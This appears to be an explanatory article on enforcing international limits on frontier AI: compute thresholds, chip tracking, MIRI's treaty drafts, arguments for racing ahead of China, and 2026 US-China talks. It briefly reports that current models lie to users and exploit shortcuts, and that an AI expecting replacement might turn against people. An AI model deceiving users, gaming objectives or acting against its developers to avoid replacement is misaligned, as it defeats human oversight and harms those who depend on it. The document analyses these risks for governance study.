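# Enforcing global limits on AI under military and commercial competition

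## Why a way to control AI would have to be enforced everywhere

Enforcing global limits on artificial intelligence (AI) means getting every developer that can build the most capable AI systems to meet the necessary safety requirements, whichever country or company it belongs to. This political problem would remain even if researchers learned how to make AI safe. States compete for military advantage and companies compete for customers, so both have reasons to skip precautions that slow them down. Some writers want an international limit backed by inspections and penalties. Others would rather keep the more careful states in the lead, or deter rivals by threatening to sabotage their projects, and some think the race is overstated.

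Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Building them takes a great deal of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI. Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every domain. A control method is any technique that reliably keeps an advanced AI acting as people intend and under their authority. No current method does this, but suppose someone found one that did.

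Even with a way to control AI, humanity would still have to solve what the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, calls the "coordination problem". This means stopping people from abusing powerful AI against other people and avoiding accidental loss of control "anywhere on the planet". If coordination were perfect, a control method would not be essential, because humanity could decline to run the dangerous experiments.

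### From one safe system to all of them

A control method works only on the systems to which a developer applies it. If one laboratory uses a perfect method and another does not, the second laboratory's models are as dangerous as ever. Weaker safeguards already have this problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to adopt them. The misuse it describes, including cyberattacks and fake sexual images, differs greatly from a superintelligence escaping control, but in both cases a safeguard can exist without being used.

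Developers leave out safeguards partly because of the safety tax, which is the time, money or capability they give up to make a system safe. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that a higher tax gives developers a stronger incentive to skip safeguards. Their example is a rule that nobody may build anything better than the AI of 2010. It would prevent a catastrophe if everyone followed it, but the benefits of more capable systems are so large that many developers would break it.

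Dung and Mai also compared seven safety techniques against seven general ways in which such techniques can fail. Those with a low "alignment tax" (the added expense or lost performance from making an AI safe), such as training a model on human ratings of its answers, had almost all the same weaknesses. The two with the fewest weaknesses were "Scientist AI", a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own, and a method in which a person breaks every hard task into pieces for weaker AIs to solve. Both have a high alignment tax, and Dung and Mai expect private laboratories to reject them for fear of falling behind. Their comparison is exploratory and based on reasoning, not new experiments.

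Measurements of the tax vary. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which a team trained a reasoning model on two safety datasets and found that larger gains in safety came with larger losses in general ability. By contrast, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that a method of adding synthetic text to a model's early training data has only a marginal effect on its general capabilities. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other, which seems right. Nobody knows how large the tax would be for a method good enough for superintelligence. If there were no tax, or the method improved the product, much of the enforcement problem would go away. Companies already train on human ratings without a treaty requiring it, because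 the training makes their models more useful.

If a way to control AI puts the developers who use it at a substantial disadvantage, competition makes it harder for them to adopt. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes how this happens. One company cuts its safety testing to release sooner, which improves its expected position and worsens everyone else's. The others cut their testing to keep up. They all end up with less safety than they wanted and in roughly the same places in the race. Competition alone does not cause this. Drug companies also compete hard, but they rarely race to the bottom on safety, because regulators reject untested drugs and courts make careless firms pay damages. A national AI regulator would have a harder job than a drug regulator, though, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger people far outside the country that allowed it, whereas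 a carelessly approved drug mostly harms patients in the country that approved it.

### The least cautious developer

The risk therefore depends heavily on whoever is least careful. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the tendency for a harmful act to happen too often when any one of several agents can carry it out alone, each on its own judgement. For example, many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits, but it took only one grazier, Thomas Austin, who did so in 1859 thinking a few could do little harm.

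In their model, *N* agents each want to act only if the act would do good. Its true value is *V*, and each agent sees *V* plus a random error. If *V* is negative, each agent has some probability *p* of mistaking the act for a good one. The probability that at least one agent goes ahead is then

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

which climbs towards certainty as *N* grows. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1 and a true value of −1, *p* is about 16%, and four agents are enough to bring the chance that somebody acts to about one half. Nobody in the model is selfish. Developers who also stand to gain money or power have a further reason to go ahead.

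The same formula applies to a control method. If ten developers are able to build a dangerous system, and each has an independent 5% chance per year of building it without the method, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Over five years it is about 92%. If nine of the ten were perfectly reliable but the tenth had a 40% chance of its own, the yearly risk would still be 40%. These figures are illustrative, and independence is their weakest assumption. An alarming accident might make all ten careful at once, or one developer's decision to skip the method might push the others to follow.

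Agents who know about the unilateralist's curse can correct for it by demanding stronger evidence before they act. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, the estimated benefit needed to justify acting rises from 0.54 with two agents to 1 with four. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats it as a mistake to apply the curse to all agents regardless of how they reason. Bostrom and colleagues also concede that lone dissenters have often done good, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. These points are fair for well-meaning people who know they can be wrong, but they are less reassuring about a developer that expects to profit from going first.

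National law does not remove the difficulty either. If every developer obeys its own government, governments make the choice, and the one that views the project most favourably is the most likely to permit it. Agreement among everyone concerned can work. In 1974 American microbiologists halted research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, until a conference at Asilomar settled on guidelines in February 1975. But that pause involved one profession, largely in one country, and lasted only months.

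The number of capable developers is also hard to limit. The *Singapore Consensus* puts open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. Users can remove these models' safeguards fairly easily, and nobody can recall a model after its release. Hardware is scarcer. In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) estimated that the world had around 200 chip factories, each costing billions of dollars. Even so, they thought enough computers to create advanced AI might already exist. The cost of reaching any given level of AI performance has kept falling since then.

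### Local and global solutions

Turchin and colleagues call a safety solution local if it affects only one AI. Giving a system good goals and confining it to a sealed computer are both local solutions. A global solution ensures that no AI anywhere on Earth is dangerous. A local solution can become global if it spreads to everyone else, for example through an international agreement, or if the first AI built that way becomes the only power in the world. Turchin and colleagues sort global solutions into four groups, mainly by how many advanced AIs would exist.

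"No AI" covers bans, limits on scarce inputs such as chip factories, and outright destruction. They thought a ban would be unworkable in a divided world unless a spectacular accident changed minds, and unethical because it would forgo AI's benefits. Destruction is worse, because although high-altitude nuclear explosions could wreck most unshielded electronics, mass starvation might follow, and the problem would return once industry recovered.

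Under "one AI", the first superintelligence prevents any others from appearing. The researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a milder version, the "AI Nanny", a system somewhat smarter than humans that would use worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots to keep things stable while people work out what to do next. Critics replied that making the Nanny safe would mean solving nearly all the safety problems it was meant to postpone. Building it would probably also require a world government.

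In a "net of AIs", many systems watch one another and together outmatch any one that turns dangerous, much as an immune system deals with a cancerous cell. Laboratories could encourage this by sharing their results, so that none gets far ahead. But openness may also speed up dangerous research, and a single AI could release a lethal virus before the others reacted.

The last group, "humans inside AI", would build advanced AI around people, through brain implants, computer emulations of human minds, or organisations that combine staff and machines. Emulation is far off, if it is possible at all. A stronger AI that no longer needed its human parts might emerge inside such a system, so Turchin and colleagues conclude that these systems would need AI police too.

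All four groups include some form of policing, but Turchin and colleagues prefer methods that spread because they are attractive, such as selling safety as a service, much as firms sell antivirus software. That would reduce the burden of adding safeguards and bring in many developers. It would not reach a developer that wanted no safeguards, and a buyer could still give a well-controlled AI a dangerous goal. Much of their catalogue is speculative and predates current systems, but the distinction between local and global solutions does not depend on it.

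### What enforcement consists of

Enforcement combines a rule, a means of detecting violations, and a response that deters or stops them. Turchin and colleagues take the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. It sets safety protocols and inspects its members, and when inspection fails, a coalition of states can impose sanctions, as against Iran and North Korea, or use force, as in Iraq. They think an AI agency would have to act faster and exert tighter control, possibly backed by cyber or even nuclear weapons, which would make it a world government for this one purpose.

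*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that coordination does not require identical regulation everywhere, but does require attention to the gaps that open when companies develop and use AI across borders. Enforcement therefore has to reach every place where a capable developer could work, whatever the local law. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) adds that countries need to cooperate because the supply chain for AI hardware is global, so one country would struggle to verify compliance alone. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports that participation in joint assessments of frontier risks is currently limited, and that standards and procedures are confined to a few countries.

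Military rivalry makes all this harder. In an arms race, each side expands its military capability in response to the other, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before 1914. Many arms races stem from a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond. A state might build powerful AI purely to defend its networks, but its neighbours would still see a system that could attack theirs. Each state then has a reason to hurry and to see the safety tax as an advantage for the other side. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that developers in the United States and China already keep the tax as low as they can for the sake of speed, citing major laboratories that closed their safety teams. This is weak evidence for such a broad claim, because companies close teams for many reasons.

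### Could one AI, or good defences, do the job instead?

One careful developer could be enough if the first superintelligence were well controlled and far enough ahead of everything else to find and stop dangerous projects. Turchin and colleagues take this idea seriously but think it very risky. If an AI built in the United States shut down a project in China, international law might treat that as an act of war. A rival that expected such a shutdown could strike first, perhaps with nuclear weapons, and might do so just because it learned of the plan. The scheme also requires a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. Everyone else would be at the mercy of that holder, and Bengio worries about this kind of abuse of power. In a gentler version, the first AI would limit the danger from other AIs without preventing their creation. Both versions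 are still global enforcement, carried out by one party without anyone else's agreement.

A more modest hope is that strong defences would let society tolerate a few violators. This might be possible if society could patch software quickly, screen orders for synthetic DNA and contain a rogue system. The *Singapore Consensus* now treats societal resilience as a main area of research, alongside prevention. Early failures may also be survivable. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* suggests that the first AIs to turn against people may be no stronger than humanity, because a system that expects its developer to replace it within months might act even if it is likely to fail.

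If defences stopped nine out of ten uncontrolled systems, the yearly chance in the earlier calculation that at least one got through would fall from 40% to about 5%. The chance over twenty years would still be about 63%, and even that assumes the defences kept stopping nine in ten as the violators' systems improved. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, doubts that they would. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI about as able as a human expert at nearly any mental task.) Attack may be easier than defence, and people may not trust even a well-behaved AI with the powers it would need to protect them. The remedies that Byrnes thinks might work are extreme, and one is to use force to prevent anyone from creating AGI.

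## The case for an enforced international limit

Supporters of an enforced international limit argue that no state gains from building an AI that nobody controls, so the leading powers should bind themselves first and then everyone else. Some want a halt, an agreed stop to frontier development with no fixed date for resuming, while others want a pause, which has a date or a condition for resuming.

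The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has drafted a treaty for a halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that many experts see around a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Governments impose strict precautions on nuclear power and other industries for risks hundreds of times less likely. MIRI itself is more pessimistic. Its *Summary* of the agreement calls catastrophe the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, but a 10% chance is enough for the argument to hold.

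Countries keep developing AI anyway because they fear falling behind, and one that stopped alone would gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China stopped too, but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

A government that expects to control a superintelligence may see it as a prize and find none of this persuasive. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, meaning to give it goals that fit human interests, and that developers have failed at much easier versions of the task. Current models still lie to users and exploit unintended shortcuts despite efforts to stop them. A halt would also help with misuse, mass unemployment and military instability, so a government could support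 one without believing in an AI takeover. If someone found a reliable control method, the main reason for a halt would disappear, but governments could use the same inspectors and chip registers to check that every developer adopted the method.

### A coalition led by two powers

Under MIRI's proposed agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form its first Executive Council. Most frontier development happens in these two countries, and Scher and colleagues expect their combined influence to bring in nearly all other states. Members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while reluctant states could face sanctions. Taiwan is a difficult case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and its political status is sensitive. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, under which it accepts international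 inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The council would make new decisions only by consensus. It would set policy, approve short-notice "challenge inspections" of suspect sites, and appoint the head of a technical body that tracks chips and keeps the rules up to date. Each council member could veto that body's decisions. If delay would be dangerous, the technical body's head could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

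Great powers are more likely to join an arrangement that cannot outvote them. But the United States or China could apparently veto an inspection of its own sites, or a finding that it had cheated. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having each country use its own intelligence agencies to verify that the others keep the agreement. Enforcement between the United States and China would therefore rest mostly on what each could find out about the other and was willing to do about it.

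### The limits on training and chips

The agreement measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. It measures computing capacity against the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval, monitoring and approved methods only |
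| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Cluster with the capacity of more than 16 H100s | Only in a monitored facility |

These limits are strict enough to make it illegal to train new models with as much compute as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). According to MIRI, about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. People could keep using all of these models. The technical body could also authorise special training runs, for example for medical purposes.

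A developer planning a training run in the monitored range would hand over its code, describe its data and estimate the FLOP it needed. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run. The technical body could then ask for copies of the model during training and stop the run if it saw something alarming.

A cluster of sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025 and is about the size of one at a well-funded university laboratory. At full speed, it performs about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so it would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. At a more realistic half speed, reaching 10^24 would take four years. The owner of an unmonitored cluster could therefore break the reporting rule within weeks but would need years to train anything in the prohibited range. Linking several small clusters would not legally avoid this delay, because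 the agreement counts chips that work together over a fast connection as one cluster.

All of this depends on finding the chips that already exist and tracking new ones. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because the chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier training takes thousands of them. Supply is also concentrated. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Factories that the coalition could not monitor would have to close.

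### Why the agreement restricts research

Limits on computing would not be enough by themselves for long. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year, so the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink at the same rate to keep the same degree of control. A limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year and to a fifth of an H100 after four, about as powerful as an ordinary home computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

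Sudden advances would give even less warning. One estimate is that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computing operations needed about sevenfold on its own, equal to around two years of ordinary progress.

The agreement restricts research into more efficient AI chips, chip manufacturing, and training spread across many sites. It also covers methods that would bring general-purpose AI significantly closer to superintelligence or make it much cheaper to develop. The technical body would classify each restricted line of work as either prohibited or controlled, meaning it could continue under review. Research on medical diagnosis, industrial automation and self-driving cars could continue.

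Scher and colleagues think that governments could police these rules because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research. Officials would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that the restriction may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". The restriction would certainly be broad for chip companies, which exist largely to make chips faster and more efficient. The boundary would also be hard to draw, because researchers often do not know how much a new training method will matter until they have tried it at scale.

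### From a question to the use of force

A state that suspected a violation would first ask for an explanation, and the other state would have five days to respond. The council could then arbitrate. If it confirmed a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions". Those actions would begin with trade restrictions, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, states could launch narrowly targeted cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. The attacker would have to limit harm to others, explain itself publicly and stop once the project stopped. The council would review whether the attack had been necessary and proportionate.

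Countries outside the agreement could face attack too. They would already be unable to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, and members would have to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop them from building superintelligence.

The definitions make enforcement quite easy to trigger. Nobody can prove in advance that a training run will produce superintelligence, so the agreement presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits has that aim. On paper, a company that secretly used 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a better translation system would expose its country to the same accusation as a company trying to build superintelligence. The rule that force must be proportionate would presumably rule out an airstrike in that case.

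A member could leave the agreement after twelve months' notice. During that time it would have to cooperate while the other members made sure it kept no capacity to pursue superintelligence. A government leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply, so the clause is mainly useful as a warning to the others.

MIRI does not expect governments to accept all of this at once. In the first stage it describes, the United States and China would promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking chips and research at home. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials, disclose some information about their most important AI systems, and tell each other before major training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits and jointly test ways to verify them. The binding agreement, with other countries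 joining, would come last.

### Other drafts and calls for a ban

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The draft treaty has the same limits on training and chip clusters but distributes power differently. A new International Superintelligence Agency would have a conference in which every member had one vote, and a council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. A simple majority could order a challenge inspection, and the country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

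These rules would prevent any single country from blocking an inspection, which clearly improves enforcement. But the United States and China would each have only one of 15 votes on the future of an industry they dominate, and it is hard to see why either would sign. MIRI's later version, with its two-member council, looks like a more realistic starting point, though it is weaker at constraining those two countries, the strongest developers.

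The *If Anyone Builds It* draft is also more demanding in some details. Members would have 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit. The research restrictions extend to any AI methods beyond machine learning, and officials could track the jobs and whereabouts of people who used to do restricted work. Members would promise not to treat a justified protective action as aggression and not to retaliate, which a state whose data centres had just been bombed would find difficult.

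ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, also wants to ban superintelligence. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, aimed to stop anyone from building it for 20 years. Besides limiting compute, the plan would have outlawed certain kinds of system, including AIs that improve other AIs. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests that rules based on what a system can do might capture the danger more accurately than a limit on computing. But nobody has yet defined levels of ability that determined developers could not get around, whereas inspectors can count FLOP, even though they are a crude measure of danger.

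The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published a much shorter statement in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people have signed it, including researchers and public figures. The statement does not mention inspectors, thresholds or airstrikes, so its signatories may disagree widely about enforcement.

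### When development could resume

The Future of Life Institute's two conditions do not specify who decides whether scientists agree and the public has consented. MIRI's agreement has a similar gap. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the agreement's restrictions, including a safety field with years of success, a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single global AI project under international monitoring. They leave the details to later negotiation and say the wait could last decades. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, and an agreement built for a long halt can always end early.

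Finke judges possible exit conditions by whether they reflect the actual level of danger, can be verified, respect national sovereignty and have precedent. None does well on all four. A fixed time limit is familiar and easy to verify, but it may expire before AI is safe. Progress in safety research and in society's ability to cope tracks the danger best but is harder to verify. A council of experts could judge that progress, though governments might weigh the risks differently and resent being overruled.

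Another option is to wait for a period without AI accidents or attacks. Finke considers such a period weak evidence, because models within the limits could be harmless while stronger ones were still dangerous. Someone who wanted the limits to continue could also stage an incident.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits, covering uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on its proposals after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is about the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built so far, and members would need time to respond if a country outside the agreement started building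 one.

MIRI's agreement and Finke's proposal differ in what happens when the parties disagree. Under MIRI's agreement, the limits stay until the council decides to change them, so one cautious power can keep them in place. Finke's limits expire unless the parties agree to extend them, which lets any power that wants to resume development wait them out. Governments would probably sign an agreement with an end date more readily, but Finke admits that developers who expected it to lapse could spend the time preparing for a burst of development afterwards.

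In addition, Finke's agreement limits only computing, so AI would continue to improve through better methods and data. If the threefold yearly gain in efficiency continued for five years, a training run of a fixed size would achieve what now takes 243 times as much computing. The agreement would therefore be closer to pacing, meaning continued development at an agreed slower speed, than to a stop. MIRI's research restrictions are meant to prevent this continued improvement.

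In *AI 2040: Plan A*, states reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development in 2035 and resume it in 2040. In his 2026 proposal for an international convention, the philosopher William MacAskill also expects development to resume. During the six years between Plan A's agreement and its pause, more capable AI might do useful safety research and governments might gain experience working together.

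Scher and colleagues argue against waiting because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones, which takes far more intrusive measures. Chips also keep spreading, and states may build secret facilities. If AI is used for safety research, the early systems might be too weak to solve the problem or might not be trustworthy, and systems strong enough to solve it could already be dangerous.

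The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose becomes harder to defend as time passes, though. It limits new training but lets people keep running existing models, which makes sense only while those models are safe enough. They thought it would be sufficient if governments adopted it in late 2025, but warned that further advances could undermine it. Frontier models have become much more capable since then.

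### The costs its supporters concede

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would lose useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, and companies and financial markets would lose money. Inspections might leak sensitive information. A government could also abuse its new powers to centralise computing and monitor researchers.

They respond to the objection about lost benefits by arguing that existing models would remain available and developers could continue to build specialised ones. This would preserve some of the value of AI, but not whatever more capable general systems might have achieved, for instance in medicine. Their only answer to the loss of the American lead, which Finke puts at around seven months, is their view that racing towards superintelligence is more dangerous than giving up the lead.

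Advocates of an enforced limit also respond to the concern that it could lead to authoritarian government. They argue that on the current path, a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. They add that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research, and that a treaty could keep the new enforcement powers narrow and put several countries in charge of them.

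This reply is in tension with the rest of their case, because those few people could dominate everyone else only if they could control their superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues think they probably could not. The reply still has some force, since anyone who doubts that AI will escape control has more reason to worry about who controls it. But the surveillance would begin as soon as the treaty took effect, to prevent a concentration of power that is only predicted.

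The agreement also sacrifices some security by leaving existing chips in place so that people can keep using AI. In a breakout, where a party resumes forbidden development secretly or openly, a state could quickly turn those chips to training and leave the others little time to react. If the coalition destroyed the chips and shut down the factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version as a compromise, and rely on inspections and political will to compensate for the weaker security.

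Whether the benefits of a halt outweigh these drawbacks depends mainly on the chance of catastrophe. If that chance is 10%, a halt of many years is easy to justify. Someone who puts it at one in several thousand and expects advanced AI to cure major diseases could reasonably think that a halt lasting decades would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

### What the United States and China have agreed

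Governments have gone much less far. The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met at the White House and agreed to continue the dialogue, with another meeting by November, and to open a communication channel for AI incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They did not make clear which incidents would call for a warning or what each side would have to tell the other.

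The US government now calls AI in general "super intelligence", so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not necessarily about systems that greatly exceed human ability. Xi and Trump also came to it with different aims. The Business Times reported in *'Under human control'* (2026) that Xi called for safeguards at the September summit while Trump resisted curbs.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before their next meeting, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the main result on AI was an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).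 He did not mention shared testing methods or a limit on training. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue in November.

Disputes over AI chips and export controls continued (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

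The incident channel resembles the communication channels in the second stage of MIRI's path and could be useful in an emergency. However, neither country has agreed to tell the other about major training runs, which that stage also includes. The American chip controls also serve a different purpose from those in MIRI's agreement. The United States is restricting China's access to chips to stay ahead of it, while MIRI would have both countries accept the same limit and withhold chips from countries that refused. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

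## The case for keeping ahead of rival states

Advocates of keeping ahead, like advocates of a treaty, think governments cannot simply trust each other to hold back. They conclude that if somebody is going to build extremely powerful AI, it should be the country they trust most, which for nearly all of them is the United States.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a widely read version of the argument in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to bring a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and thought the survival of the free world was at stake in the race with China. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman wrote in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that this view was gaining influence,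 although most American policymakers still wanted a general lead in technology and had not committed to racing to build superintelligence.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but sets out the case for it in four premises. The first is that developers can build AGI soon. The second is that a state that controls AGI while its rivals do not will gain a decisive advantage, because AI workers would speed up its economy and research, and it could turn that superiority into military strength. The third is that every other state's security then depends on who has the advantage. The fourth is that at least one rival is already racing or is likely to start. A government that accepts all four should avoid rules that slow its own developers and should try to slow those of other states.

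Advocates also think a lead makes AI safer. A country with a one-year lead, unlike one with a one-month lead, can stop for six months to fix a dangerous system and still be ahead. Safety researchers may also need the most powerful models, both to study and to help with their research. A leading country has more leverage in negotiations, since it can offer access to its chips and models in return for limits and has less to lose if the talks fail. The sooner AGI arrives, the sooner people get any new medicines and economic growth it brings.

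### Why advocates distrust an agreement

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, an article for the American think tank National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China would sign an agreement and then cheat. They expect that American courts would enforce the rules against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure nobody obeyed them in China. China is also behind in advanced models and chips, so it would gain from a limit that slowed everyone else while it sped up. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty, which the other parties knew about and did not punish, and the Soviet Union's poor compliance with nuclear agreements.

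Those who favor keeping ahead of rival states also think verification would be almost impossible, because the same model can do legal work, write scam emails and help design proteins, and an inspector could not tell these uses apart. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chip-making tools and cloud access while developing AI as fast as possible themselves. They expect the allies' control over these inputs to last up to ten years if the restrictions are well enforced.

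The unequal enforcement they describe is a serious problem for any treaty. Their point about verification is weaker, because it concerns how people use a model, whereas MIRI's agreement would count chips and limit training. Their own policy also depends on tracking chips. They maintain that nobody can inspect or cap computing power, yet they want strict controls on cloud services and on chips that have already been sold. They acknowledge how leaky the present controls are: Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. If governments learned to stop such leaks, they would also have some of the tools they need to verify a treaty. If they did not, the American lead would be shorter than Dodge and Hochberg hope. (They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude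 wrote most of the section in which they make this argument, with their editing.)

### What Washington means by winning

The US government has adopted the language of a race. It called its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race* and described victory as imperative for the country and its allies. Dodge and Hochberg criticize the plan for mentioning China only twice and lacking a geopolitical perspective. At the United Nations in September 2026, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and promised that the United States would keep leading safely and responsibly, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He has also said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

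In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" that includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton, who leads the force, is the Director of National Intelligence, so the administration evidently treats AI as a matter of national security as well as business.

The government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* opens by declaring that America is in a race for "Super Intelligence" and intends to win it. The term again means AI in general, since Trump's September order applies it to whatever US law already defines as AI, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The reason the website gives for racing is that whoever builds the largest "ecosystem" will set global standards and collect the economic and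 security rewards. A race of that kind has no finishing line, and the country that comes second is poorer and less influential but not at the winner's mercy, whereas Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the winner gaining much more.

### Would a lead be decisive?

To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, a state would have to overcome the rival's nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman add that the leap in military capability would have to be very sudden, because other states would otherwise keep up or intervene.

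Some analysts think AI could let a state attack a nuclear-armed rival without facing retaliation. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that AI might locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers so that a first strike could destroy them all, or make a missile defence that lets nothing through. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that fast autonomous weapons might disable command systems before anyone could order retaliation.

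The political scientist James Fearon considers all of this unlikely in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from the research organisation RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Fearon points out that before nuclear weapons, a state's safety depended on how its forces and its allies' forces compared with its enemy's. A nuclear state can destroy an enemy's cities without defeating its army first. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but the United States cannot safely invade it, and faster economic growth or better drones would not change that.

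The leader would therefore need either a first strike that destroyed every weapon or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to hit submarines, trucks, bombers and buried warheads at about the same time, with thousands of steps going right and no chance of a realistic rehearsal. Suppose the enemy had 100 launchers and AI raised the chance of destroying each one to 99%. If these chances were independent, the probability that at least one launcher survived would be

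1 − 0.99^100

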